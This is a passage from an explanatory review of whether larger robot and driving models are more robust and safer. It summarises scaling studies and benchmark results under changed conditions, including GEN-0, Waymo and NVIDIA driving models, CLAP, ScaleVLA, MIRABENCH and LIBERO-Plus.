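The benefit of more parameters may depend on how much data there is, contrary to what a single power law for size implies. The robotics company Generalist reported evidence for this in a November 2025 post, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. It trained models of different sizes on data from a 270,000-hour collection of recordings of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The 1-billion-parameter models stopped improving early in training, even when they processed more data. The 6- and 7-billion-parameter models continued to improve, and the largest did best. Generalist calls the stalling "ossification" and thinks earlier robotics research missed it because it used too little data.

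In its own tests, Generalist gave the model recordings of a task withheld from training and measured how far its predictions of the person's next action were from what the person did. No robot moves during this test. Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, but these varied the amount of pretraining data, not the size of the model. The post therefore doesn't show whether the 7-billion-parameter model completes more tasks than the 1-billion-parameter one, or whether it does less damage.

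The withheld task makes the result more relevant to changed conditions than a test on familiar tasks would be. But it is only one task, and because no model between 1 and 6 billion parameters was tested, the stalling could end at any size in that range. That size presumably also depends on the data. A laboratory with a few hundred hours of recordings may never have enough data for a 1-billion-parameter model to be too small.

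More data did not always help in Generalist's experiments either. The company compared recordings of specific tasks, recordings of people doing whatever they liked, and a category in between. For one supplier's data, combining the last two raised the prediction error by about 3% compared with either alone, in all three groups of test tasks. But the combination did better on another measure, which penalises a model for producing actions far from the demonstrated one. *Rethinking VLA Scaling* (2026) reports that mixing data from different robots can reduce performance, and *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that high precision follows its own data law. An exponent measured on putting a bowl on a plate may therefore not hold for plugging in a cable.

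### From 64% to 99%

In April 2026 Generalist presented a successor, GEN-1, and reported an average success rate of 99% on tasks where GEN-0 reached 64%. These averages match the three tasks for which the company gives separate figures:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

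If the figures are right, failures fell from 36% to 1%. Generalist gives no parameter count for GEN-1, so we can't tell whether a larger model contributed to the improvement. The company reports that the training data grew to more than half a million hours and that it used more computation. It also changed the pretraining method, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and developed new techniques for running the model. It writes that GEN-1 is more accurately a system than a model.

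As a rough estimate, a power law with an exponent of −0.331 and no offset implies that cutting failures 36-fold through size alone would take about 50,000 times as many parameters. Nobody has built a robot model nearly that large, so either the other changes caused most of the reduction or the pooled exponent is wrong for these tasks.

GEN-1's results come from repetitive work, such as folding a box 200 times in a row, and Generalist acknowledges that other tasks it tried did not reach 99%. It also describes robots that recover from situations outside their training, for example by using the other hand to regrasp a washer that someone has bumped. This could make a robot safer in an unfamiliar situation. But the robots' unplanned behaviour also includes shaking a bag or reaching for a falling object, and Generalist concedes that such behaviour is sometimes a liability, because success also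 requires a robot to avoid certain actions.

### How large should a driving model be?

Car companies have recorded enough driving to vary model size, data and computation systematically. They also have simulators for closed-loop tests, in which the model's actions change what it observes next. An open-loop test, such as Generalist's prediction test, only compares the model's predictions with a recording.

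*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes 84 models trained at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. The models had from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters and were trained on data from about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model uses five seconds of history to predict the movements of up to eight road users over the next 11 seconds.

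The researchers fixed seven budgets of computation and trained models of different sizes within each. A larger model needs more computation per example, so within the same budget it learns from fewer examples. As size increases, the error therefore first falls and then rises again. The bottom of this U-shaped curve is the compute-optimal size. Baniodeh and colleagues found that it grows with the budget $C$ roughly as

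$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.63}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{0.44}$$

where $D$ is the number of training examples. With ten times the computation, the best model has about 4.3 times as many parameters and learns from about 2.8 times as many examples. Baniodeh and colleagues describe this as model size growing 1.5 times as fast as the data, which refers to the ratio of the exponents.

For a fixed amount of computation, a larger model can be worse. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models for the same computation. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because a driving model needs more data to learn uncommon kinds of driving. The ratio may not apply to VLAs, which start from a network already trained on web data.

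The error also fell more slowly at the largest compute budgets, and a power law with a constant added fitted much better than a pure power law. The constant might reflect unpredictability in traffic, but Baniodeh and colleagues list other possible causes, including too little data and information lost before it reaches the model. Their models receive a list of detected objects instead of camera images, so a larger model won't account for a pedestrian the detection software missed.

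Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), most of them at NVIDIA, also found that the effects of model size and data depend on each other. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, they trained models on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving to turn camera images directly into a path for the next three seconds. Their smaller model, with 18.4 million parameters, improved more and more slowly as data was added. A version with 31.5 million parameters reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192, or 63% less. It needed 78% less data for lane changes and 68% less for turns, so its advantage was not limited to driving straight ahead. They conclude that model size and data should grow together.

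They also tested how well a scaling curve extrapolates by fitting one to the smaller model's results with up to 2,048 hours of data and using it to predict how many hours the model would need to reach a certain error. It predicted 4,793 hours, but the model had needed 8,192. If a curve can be this far off after a fourfold extrapolation, predictions over a factor of a thousand or more deserve little trust. The later curve, fitted to all the data, implies that a further 5% improvement would take another 273,000 hours.

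### Predicting well and driving well

Naumann and colleagues then let their models drive in a simulator, on two motorway routes with little traffic, and measured the average distance before the car left the road. This distance increased until the training set reached 256 hours and then levelled off at about 1 km, although the open-loop prediction error was still falling at 8,192 hours, 32 times as much data. Enlarging the part of the smaller model that plans the path did not help.

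The covariate shift described earlier is probably part of the reason, since the recordings seldom show a driver steering back after drifting off course. The difference between the simulator's images and real ones may also contribute. Naumann and colleagues tried to compensate for it by altering the training images. This didn't work, but the simulator could still be a cause.

At Waymo, by contrast, closed-loop failures fell as training computation increased, roughly in line with the prediction error. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier studies to the fact that those studies compared models with different architectures. That can't be the whole explanation, because Naumann and colleagues kept the architecture the same while increasing the data. A more plausible reason is that Waymo's models work from detected objects, which look much the same in simulation as on the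 road, and use five seconds of history rather than the single moment that NVIDIA's models use.

Baniodeh and colleagues ask whether larger models are "safer and more competent drivers", but their closed-loop test can't quite show this, for two reasons. First, model size, data and computation all increased together, so the improvement can't be attributed to size alone. Second, a simulated 30-second trip counts as a failure if the car causes a collision, or if it covers a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver did. The researchers adjusted every model to be about equally assertive, so a model could not score well just by driving timidly, but they report only the total number of failures. Suppose a smaller model had 90 failures for distance and 10 for collisions, while a larger model had 75 and 15. The curve would show a 10% improvement even though collisions rose by half.

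### What an average error leaves out

A curve of average prediction error doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose one robot arm is off by 1 mm in each of 1,000 steps, and another is exactly right in 999 steps and off by 3.2 cm in the other. Their mean squared errors are almost the same. But if each arm is holding a hot pan 2 cm from someone's hand, only the second arm makes an error large enough to hit the hand.

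Common situations also dominate the average. In Naumann and colleagues' data, 92% of the driving is lane keeping. With the full training set, the smaller model's predicted position after three seconds is off by 0.91 m on average, close to the 0.88 m for lane keeping. The error for turns is 1.73 m. Predictions for turns could get noticeably worse without much effect on the overall curve.

Severity can even move in the opposite direction from the average error. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a driving model, with 50 million and 7 billion parameters, both trained on 70 million images. The larger version's predicted paths were 3% closer to the human driver's, but its collision rate was 14% higher. This isn't a clean test of size, because the two versions use different vision networks with different pretraining, and the test set has only 100 scenarios.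 But path error and collision rate also moved in opposite directions when size stayed fixed. Training one VLA on 700,000 images to predict future images as well as actions cut its path error by 5% but raised its collision rate by 11%. The same change to another VLA raised its path error by 4% and cut its collision rate by 8%. With 70 million images, the change improved both measures for both VLAs, so the two often do move together, but one is not a safe substitute for the other.

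A model's collision rate can fall without the model learning to anticipate danger. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained driving policies on increasing amounts of data and found that collisions fell along a curved power law, which flattened after about 20,000 scenes for behaviour cloning. They then tried to predict another vehicle's position a few seconds ahead from the policies' internal activations. With more data, the policies got better at ignoring distant vehicles. But in runs that ended in a collision, the signal for the vehicle the policy was about to hit became strong only in the last second or so.

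That evidence has a selection problem, since a policy that detects a vehicle early may avoid it, and the encounter is then missing from the sample of collisions. A second experiment by Jeon and colleagues doesn't have this problem. They removed all the other vehicles from the scenes, which should make driving easier, but the policies left the road more often. The policies had apparently learned to use other traffic as a cue for where to drive. More data reduced this effect, but Jeon and colleagues did not vary model size, so it is unknown whether more parameters would also reduce it.

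Finally, a scaling curve covers only the conditions in its test set. Naumann and colleagues tested in different places from those in the training data, a stricter test than many, but deliberately kept the same mix of roads, daylight and weather. About 5% of the driving was on snow or ice. A condition that makes up 5% of the test has little influence on the curve, and one that never occurs has none. If none of 10,000 test runs includes a burning pan, a model that would put the lid on and a model that would carry the pan to the curtains can have the same curve. The unfamiliar conditions that set the error floor discussed earlier are the ones most likely to be missing from the test.

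## Experiments that vary size and then change the conditions

Some researchers train robot models of several sizes on the same demonstrations, then test them after moving the objects, rewording the instructions or changing the background. Most of these changes are ordinary variation, but the experiments can show whether a larger model loses less performance when conditions change, which a curve of average error can't show.

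### What image and language models suggest

Researchers have studied robustness for longer in image and language models than in robots. A larger model can do better under changed conditions for two reasons. It may depend less on the conditions of its training, or it may simply be better at the task everywhere. Effective robustness separates the two. Researchers plot out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy for many ordinary models and fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts the first from the second. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance from that curve:

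$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f))$$

If models with 80% accuracy on familiar images usually reach 60% on unfamiliar ones, a model with 80% accuracy on familiar images and 65% on unfamiliar ones has an effective robustness of 5 percentage points.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) applied this measure to 204 image classifiers. For most of them, accuracy on photographs from new sources stayed close to a single curve when plotted against standard accuracy. A better classifier usually did better on new photographs too, but only by about as much as its standard accuracy predicted. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar patterns for satellite images and wildlife cameras, but a much weaker one for tissue slides from a new hospital. Models trained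 on captioned web images later did much better on new photographs than their standard accuracy predicted. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) attributed this mainly to the variety of the training data.

Size seems to give even less protection against deliberate attack. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on tasks such as spam detection while an attacker tried to cause wrong answers. Without training against attacks, larger models tended to be somewhat more robust, but chance differences between training runs could outweigh the effect of doubling a model's size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold. The full study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025), covered more model families and concluded that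 larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

Size did help once the models were trained on attacked examples labeled with the correct answers, a method called adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer of these examples to become robust, but more computation. In the 2024 experiments, training against one kind of attack also gave some protection against another, but only in large enough models. If robot models behave similarly, a larger one would learn more from each recording of a near-accident, but it would still need those recordings.

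### From 0.8 to 4 billion parameters

Early evidence from robots favoured larger models. In 2023, Brohan and colleagues tested RT-2 with unseen objects, backgrounds and environments. The version with 55 billion parameters succeeded in about 62% of attempts and the version with 5 billion in about 44%. But a 12-billion-parameter version built on a different pretrained model also reached about 62%, so the choice of pretrained model mattered as well. Without pretraining, the 5-billion-parameter version succeeded in less than 10% of attempts. *VLM4VLA* (2026) also found that VLAs with 3 and 7 billion parameters both did much worse in simulation when they started from random parameters instead of pretrained ones.

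A cleaner comparison needs several sizes from one model family. In *CLAP*, Ishitoya, Siburian and colleagues (2026) used three Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters (0.8B, 2B and 4B). They trained all of each model's parameters on the LIBERO demonstrations for 17,000 steps, with the same batch size and learning rate.

The baseline, VLA-0, outputs each chunk of eight movements as 56 whole numbers between 0 and 1,000. CLAP first outputs a short description, such as "move forward 3 cm, tilt right 1 degree, close gripper", and then the numbers. The idea is that a pretrained model has learned to produce sentences, and training it to output only numbers damages some of what it learned. A fixed template generates the descriptions, so nobody has to label the demonstrations by hand.

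A third variant, CLAP with masking, hides some of the action numbers during training that the model would normally use to predict the next one, so the model has to rely more on the image, the instruction and the description.

Ishitoya and colleagues tested all nine policies on standard LIBERO and then, without further training, on LIBERO-PRO. LIBERO-PRO changes the same tasks by replacing objects with unfamiliar-looking ones of the same category, moving objects to new positions, rephrasing the instruction, or altering the task itself. The last two columns below are calculated from their results. "Distance from the line" is a rough version of effective robustness, based on a straight line fitted to the nine pairs of scores.

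| Method | Size | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | Retention | Distance from the line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-0 | 0.8B | 76.1% | 34.5% | 45% | −0.5 |
| VLA-0 | 2B | 75.9% | 32.9% | 43% | −2.0 |
| VLA-0 | 4B | 64.2% | 30.6% | 48% | +1.6 |
| CLAP | 0.8B | 89.6% | 40.0% | 45% | −1.7 |
| CLAP | 2B | 90.8% | 44.0% | 48% | +1.7 |
| CLAP | 4B | 84.9% | 41.5% | 49% | +2.1 |
| CLAP with masking | 0.8B | 85.7% | 34.8% | 41% | −5.0 |
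| CLAP with masking | 2B | 89.1% | 41.6% | 47% | +0.1 |
| CLAP with masking | 4B | 88.1% | 44.8% | 51% | +3.8 |

The baseline's score under changed conditions falls from 34.5% to 30.6% as the model grows. Ishitoya and colleagues suggest that a larger model's pretrained behavior is harder to change, so training on bare numbers damages its general knowledge more. The retention figures don't support this very well, because the 4B baseline retains 48% of its standard score, slightly more than the smaller ones. Its decline therefore partly reflects weaker performance overall.

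The whole decline comes from the spatial-relations tasks, one of LIBERO's four task groups. The 4B baseline completed only 37.6% of those tasks even under the original conditions, compared with about 78% for the smaller baselines. On the other three groups, the baselines completed an average of 30%, 30% and 32% of tasks under changed conditions, from smallest to largest. The 4B baseline evidently failed to learn the spatial tasks well, and the changed conditions had little to do with it.

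The larger models do better, however, when the policies are compared by their distance from the line. All three 4B policies lie above it and all three 0.8B policies lie below it, with an average gap of about 5 points. This suggests that the larger models may depend less on familiar conditions, an effect obscured by the low standard scores of two of the 4B policies. The evidence is weak because the line is based on only nine policies from one model family, and a second round of training could shift their scores by several points.

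The training budget may also have put the 4B models at a disadvantage. When Ishitoya and colleagues trained the 2B baseline for six times as long, its standard LIBERO score rose to 90.0%, close to what CLAP reached after 17,000 steps. They did not publish longer runs for the 4B models, which may have needed more steps or a different learning rate.

Method affected performance at least as much as size did. Adding the description raised the 2B model's LIBERO-PRO score by 11 points, while going from 0.8B to 4B with the same method raised the score by at most 10. Most of the description's benefit came from its content. On standard LIBERO, the 2B model reached only 79.0% with a prefix of random words of the same length, but 88.7% with a plain list of the planned displacements.

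### New wording and new positions

That 10-point gain, in CLAP with masking, is very unevenly spread over the four kinds of change:

| Change | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased instruction | 54% | 77% | 83% |
| Unfamiliar-looking object | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| Altered task | 20% | 20% | 24% |
| Object in a new position | 0.2% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Almost three quarters of the gain comes from tests with rephrased instructions. This makes sense, since a larger language model has probably learned more about which sentences mean the same thing.

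Every policy failed on most attempts when the objects were moved to new positions. The three methods, three sizes and four groups of tasks give 36 success rates, of which the highest is 10.4% and 21 are zero.

The underspecification discussed earlier would explain this. When a bowl stands in nearly the same place in all 50 demonstrations of a task, the demonstrations fit both "reach for this place" and "reach for the bowl". Web pretraining may help a larger model recognise the bowl, but the web contains few examples of how to guide this arm to a new position. A robot that can't adjust to a moved bowl is unlikely to cope with a child's hand in an unexpected place, even if it handles new wording well.

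### Levelling off after 4 billion

Several other groups have varied size within a family, and they mostly found an improvement up to about 4 billion parameters and little after that. *StarVLA-α* describes Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each trained on several benchmarks at once. On standard LIBERO, size made almost no difference (97.8%, 97.8% and 98.2%). A harder set of simulated tests with a Google robot had one version that imitates the original workplace and another that varies features such as lighting and background. The models scored 65%, 79% and 80% in the first and 62%, 74% and 73% in the second, so they retained 94%, 93% and 91% of their scores. The 4B model was clearly better than the 2B model, but it lost about the same share of its score when the scene varied.

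*RoboSeed* (2026) compares four sizes of Qwen3.5 in another simulator, with 5,000 runs per size in clean scenes and another 5,000 in randomised ones:

| Size | Clean scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 80.8% | 80.5% |
| 2B | 84.3% | 83.9% |
| 4B | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| 9B | 84.0% | 83.7% |

The 9B model did slightly worse than the 4B model in both kinds of scene. Every size kept at least 99% of its clean score. The losses may be this small because the training data already contained randomised scenes, in which case the test isn't really out of distribution. All the models received the same number of training updates, and the 9B model might have improved with more.

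The family of the pretrained model can matter more than its size. *VLANeXt Family* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares four backbones (the pretrained models on which a VLA rests), using the same training recipe for each, on one group of LIBERO tasks and on altered versions of them. Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters did better than the 2-billion version, in line with the other studies, but the 2-billion version did better than two 3-billion models from other families. Wu and colleagues also suggest that some earlier work found no benefit from stronger backbones because the part of the network that turns the backbone's output into movements may have been too small to use that output well. If so, a test that enlarges only the backbone can underestimate what a larger system could do.

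### A backbone with 552 billion parameters

All of these models are small next to the largest language models, so the levelling off might be temporary. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ScaleVLA* with backbones of 2 to 552 billion parameters. They kept each backbone's parameters fixed and trained only an action head, a separate network that turns the backbone's internal representation of the images and instruction into movements. The action head had the same architecture and initial parameters each time, apart from the width of its input.

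They ran the LIBERO-PRO tests with changed surroundings and changed objects on two groups of tasks. The standard score in the table below is the average for the same two groups, weighted to match the LIBERO-PRO average.

| Backbone | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 93.0% | 29.3% | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 95.3% | 22.8% | 24% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2B | 88.0% | 23.3% | 26% |
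| Cosmos-Reason2, 8B | 92.1% | 31.3% | 34% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32B | 96.3% | 30.1% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552B | 97.4% | 45.1% | 46% |

Up to 32 billion parameters, the standard scores rise with size in both families, but the scores under changed conditions don't rise consistently. Under those conditions, Qwen's score fell 6.5 points when the model became 16 times as large, while Cosmos's score rose 8 points between 2B and 8B and then stopped improving. The 552B backbone reached 45.1%, about 14 points more than any of the others. Its standard score was only about 1 point higher than the larger Cosmos model's, so standard LIBERO would show almost none of this gain.

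The result is the best evidence so far that a very large backbone can make a VLA more robust, but it can't be credited to size alone. The 552B model has a different developer, pretraining data and architecture, and it uses only part of its parameters for each token. In another of the paper's tests, it also received more input tokens per observation (568 instead of 212). Yu and colleagues tested no backbone between 32B and 552B, so it is unclear whether the improvement is gradual, and they trained each policy only once.

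The gain also varied between tests. In the tasks about picking out objects, the 552B backbone scored 31.2% when the surroundings changed, slightly lower than the 32B Cosmos model's 32.4%. Yu and colleagues report no LIBERO-PRO results for objects in new positions, the change that made every policy in the CLAP study fail. They did move objects in their tests on a real robot.

Results were similar in RoboCasa, a second simulator, using kitchens that were not in the training data. With 100 demonstrations per task, the backbones from 2B to 32B succeeded in 43% to 46% of runs, and the 552B backbone succeeded in 55%.

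The 552B backbone also learned more from few demonstrations. On one group of LIBERO tasks, it reached 87.8% with 10 demonstrations per task, while the 2B Cosmos model reached 85.6% with 50. This could matter for rare hazards, because developers will never have many recordings of them. However, part of the advantage came from the short training run. With five demonstrations per task and 5,000 training steps, the large model scored 77% and the small one 39%. After 40,000 steps, the small model had reached 70%, while the large one had stopped improving early. The fixed training budget therefore favoured the larger model in these tests, though it may have favoured the smaller ones in the CLAP study.

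### Size on real robots

Tests on physical robots involve far fewer trials. Ishitoya and colleagues trained CLAP on 120 demonstrations in which an arm put a toy carrot, a toy tomato or a cube on a plate. They then added two objects absent from the training data, a silver watering can and an orange toy car similar in colour to the carrot. Each policy had 20 trials in each condition. The researchers did not give confidence intervals, so the 95% intervals below are calculated from the number of successes using Wilson's method.

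| Policy | Familiar scene | With unfamiliar distractors |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-0, 2B | 15% (5% to 36%) | 5% (1% to 24%) |
| CLAP, 0.8B | 35% (18% to 57%) | 10% (3% to 30%) |
| CLAP, 2B | 60% (39% to 78%) | 60% (39% to 78%) |

With distractors, the 2B policy succeeded in 12 trials and the 0.8B policy in two. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large, so the larger model is almost certainly better in the cluttered scene. It is less certain that distractors reduced its success rate by a smaller proportion. The smaller model's fall from seven successes without distractors to two with them could be chance. The larger model's score did not change, but its true success rate could have dropped by up to about 30 percentage points. Ishitoya and colleagues did not test the 4B model on the robot, so it is unknown whether the improvement continues beyond 2B.

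Yu and colleagues used a two-armed robot that had to pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. In the unfamiliar trials they shifted or rotated the charger or moved the power strip.

| Backbone | Familiar positions | Unfamiliar positions | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2B | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 83% |
| π0.5's backbone | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552B | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 59% |

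The largest backbone had the most successes in both conditions, but the 2B backbone had the highest retention, mainly because it started with fewer successes. Chance could explain all the differences in unfamiliar positions. π0.5's backbone, which has about 3 billion parameters and had already been trained on a large amount of robot data, came within one success of the 552B backbone in each condition. Training on robot data may therefore give a smaller model much of the benefit of size on this task.

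The same experiment includes a rare observation about harm. The 2B policy triggered several safety stops because the arms had too little clearance, while the 552B policy triggered none in its 25 trials. All the policies ran under the same safety limits. This is encouraging for larger models, but Yu and colleagues don't give the number of stops, and a stop for low clearance mostly protects the equipment. The result doesn't show what either policy would do if a person reached into the workspace.

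A larger backbone can also fail completely at a task that another backbone can do. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) compares three model families on real robots and finds that performance does not improve uniformly with size. Gemma 4 did well on the more structured tasks, but only PaliGemma2 ever folded a shirt. The families differ in much more than size, so this result is mainly a reason not to choose a backbone by its parameter count.

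### Predicting what will go wrong

A robot could avoid some accidents if it could predict them. World models are networks that take a camera image and a planned movement and generate a video of what would happen next. Developers increasingly use them as simulators, partly because dangerous failures are hard to record in reality. A world model is useful for this purpose only if its video shows a failure when the planned movement would cause one.

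Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, tested this by altering movements that would normally succeed. In some cases the gripper closes too weakly, lets go too early or overshoots the object. They then measured how often the generated video preserved the failure, using automated judges that agreed with human annotators in more than 85% of cases. Three of the world models came in two sizes:

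| World model | Size | Keeps objects consistent | Completes ordinary tasks | Preserves failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo | 2B | 21.3% | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo | 14B | 38.7% | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 | 2B | 43.3% | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 | 14B | 53.0% | 92% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos-GR1 | 2B | 30.5% | 68% | 17.5% |
| Cosmos-GR1 | 14B | 30.3% | 54% | 15.4% |

The larger version preserved fewer failures in all three pairs, although objects in the larger DreamDojo models' videos kept their shape and appearance better. A developer who tested a robot in such a model might see a weak grip hold a pan that would fall in reality. The mistake may be harder to notice because the larger model's videos look more convincing.

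The scores match fractions of about 39 test cases (19 of 39 is 48.7%, and 5 of 39 is 12.8%). If there were that few, only the first of the three drops is clearly larger than chance. That drop is also hard to interpret. The 14B DreamDojo model completes ordinary tasks in only 18% of its videos, so it can hardly have predicted true success in 87% of the failure cases. The judges looked for a difference between the video of the altered movement and that of the normal one, so the low score may mostly mean that the change in movement had little effect on the model's output. The model would still be a poor simulator of accidents in that case.

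Yang and colleagues blame the training data, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Further training on recordings from a humanoid robot, which turned the 2B DreamDojo into DreamDojo-GR1, supports this explanation. Without changing the model's size, it raised the model's completion of ordinary tasks from 14% to 92% and cut the share of failures the model preserved from 48.7% to 23.1%.

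Models that judge whether a robot's attempt is going well show a similar pattern. In *RoboValue* (2026), the larger version of one such model, TOPReward, was better at putting events in order but worse at noticing when progress had reversed and at diagnosing failure and recovery, even under familiar conditions. Two other models, RoboMeter and RoboReward, share the same 4-billion-parameter backbone, so size can't explain why RoboMeter did substantially better on two of the measures. RoboMeter's training included comparisons between attempts, which allowed it to learn from failed ones. That may not fully explain its advantage, because the two models also differ in their training data and inputs.

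## Comparisons of released models under changed conditions

Most robustness tests compare models that different groups have trained and released. These tests can help a buyer choose a robot. They can also show that parameter count alone does not guarantee robustness, for example if a model with 3 billion parameters does better than one with 7 billion when the camera moves. But they can't show how either model would perform at the other's size, because released models also differ in their pretraining, demonstrations, cameras, action format and fine-tuning.

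Testing more models doesn't necessarily solve this, because some of these differences correlate with size. OpenVLA and several other VLAs with 7 billion parameters are built on Llama 2, a language model from 2023, while some smaller VLAs are built on newer pretrained models. Differences between these larger and smaller VLAs may therefore partly reflect the age of the pretrained models.

The test software also affects scores. Fei and colleagues measured a 95.2% success rate on standard LIBERO for UniVLA, another VLA with 7 billion parameters. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, measured 79.0% for a checkpoint with the same name. Chance can explain only part of this gap, which is larger than many gaps between different models, so readers can't simply rank models using scores from different papers.

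Researchers have compared released models under changed conditions since at least 2024, when VLATest ran models with 27 million to 7.6 billion parameters in automatically generated scenes. It varied the lighting, camera, object layout and wording of the instruction, but Fei and colleagues point out that it did not break these changes down more finely.

### LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues' own benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, has 10,030 altered versions of the 40 standard LIBERO tasks. Each version makes one of the seven kinds of change listed earlier, some of them large. The main camera may move to twice its original distance or swing 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. Extra objects come from a set of 416, and new wall, floor and table textures come from a set of 950. The images may contain fog or motion blur. A rewritten instruction may call a plate a "flat surface used for holding food".

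The benchmark started with 14,000 altered tasks. Fei and colleagues removed those that all or most of their baseline models could solve, so the absolute scores depend partly on this selection. The differences between models are more informative:

| Model | Size | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7B | 76.5% | 15.6% | 20% |
| UniVLA | 7B | 95.2% | 42.9% | 45% |
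| OpenVLA-OFT, main camera only | 7B | 95.3% | 55.8% | 59% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7B | 97.1% | 69.6% | 72% |
| NORA | 3B | 87.9% | 39.0% | 44% |
| π0 | 3.5B | 94.2% | 53.6% | 57% |
| π0-FAST | about 3B | 85.5% | 61.6% | 72% |

The models with 7 billion parameters score between 15.6% and 69.6%, and all the smaller models score within that range. Other differences between the models are large enough to hide any effect of size here.

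OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are the clearest example, because they share the same 7-billion-parameter base. OpenVLA produces one movement at a time as tokens. OpenVLA-OFT produces several movements at once as continuous numbers, has an extra mechanism for linking the instruction to the image, and receives a second image from a wrist camera. Together, these changes raised the LIBERO-Plus score by 54 percentage points without a larger base model.

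Fei and colleagues also trained OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera. It scored 55.8%, so the camera accounts for roughly 14 of the 54 points. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the other changes. RIPT-VLA, which trains OpenVLA-OFT further on the original tasks by trial and error with a reward for completed tasks, scored 68.4%, slightly less than OpenVLA-OFT itself. Training on altered scenes similar to those in the test raised the score to 79.5%.

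Fei and colleagues did not test π0.5, whose backbone has only about 3 billion parameters. Later work puts its success rate on altered LIBERO tasks at around 85% (Grachev and colleagues, for example, measured 85.5%). That would make π0.5 clearly more robust than OpenVLA-OFT, a model more than twice its size, but the two test setups evidently differ. Fei and colleagues found π0-FAST more robust than π0 (61.6% against 53.6%), while Grachev and colleagues found the opposite (25.7% against 42.9%).

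### Which changes matter

The overall scores combine changes that have very different effects:

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT, main camera only | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 10.4% | 56.4% | 13.8% | 65.1% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 38.7% | 31.9% | 6.0% | 21.6% |
| Wording | 23.0% | 70.5% | 79.5% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 76.8% | 88.7% | 85.0% | 73.2% |
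| Background | 34.8% | 93.6% | 93.3% | 81.4% | 73.2% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 49.9% | 75.8% | 79.0% | 74.4% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 69.9% | 74.2% | 68.9% | 68.8% |

The wrist camera makes the most difference when the viewpoint changes, partly because the test moves only the main camera, so OpenVLA-OFT still receives one image from a familiar angle. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with a black frame, three models with a wrist camera still completed 43%, 44% and 67% of their tasks. But a second camera isn't always enough, since π0 also receives several images and scores only 13.8% when the viewpoint changes.

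A high score can also mean that a model hardly uses the input that has changed. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on one of LIBERO's four task groups barely changed, apparently because each familiar scene was enough to identify the task. Such a model performs well with reworded instructions because it hardly uses them, and it might fail to respond to an instruction to stop for the same reason.

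Several models had another weakness that the object-layout scores hide. Their performance fell only slightly when extra objects appeared on the table, but much more when the target object moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models learned the target's usual position more than its appearance. In the CLAP study, too, policies of all three sizes failed most of the time when objects moved.

Emergencies usually change several things at once. Smoke from a burning pan dims the light and blurs the image, and someone may have pushed things aside to reach the stove. Fei and colleagues therefore tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, 2,000 times for each pair, and calculated

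$$\Delta = \frac{s_0\,s_{12} - s_1\,s_2}{(s_0 + s_1 + s_2 + s_{12})^2}$$

Here $s_0$ is the success rate with neither change, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the rates with only the first or only the second, and $s_{12}$ is the rate with both. $\Delta$ is negative exactly when retention under both changes is lower than the product of the two separate retentions. If a robot retains 80% of its success rate in poor light and 70% with a noisy camera, the product is 56%, and a negative $\Delta$ means it retains less than 56% under both.

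Fei and colleagues report consistently negative values. Testing one change at a time therefore overestimates how well the model performs under several changes at once, even after accounting for the loss from each change. They tested combined changes only on OpenVLA-OFT, so it is unknown whether a larger model would lose less from the combination.

### Twenty-two kinds of fault

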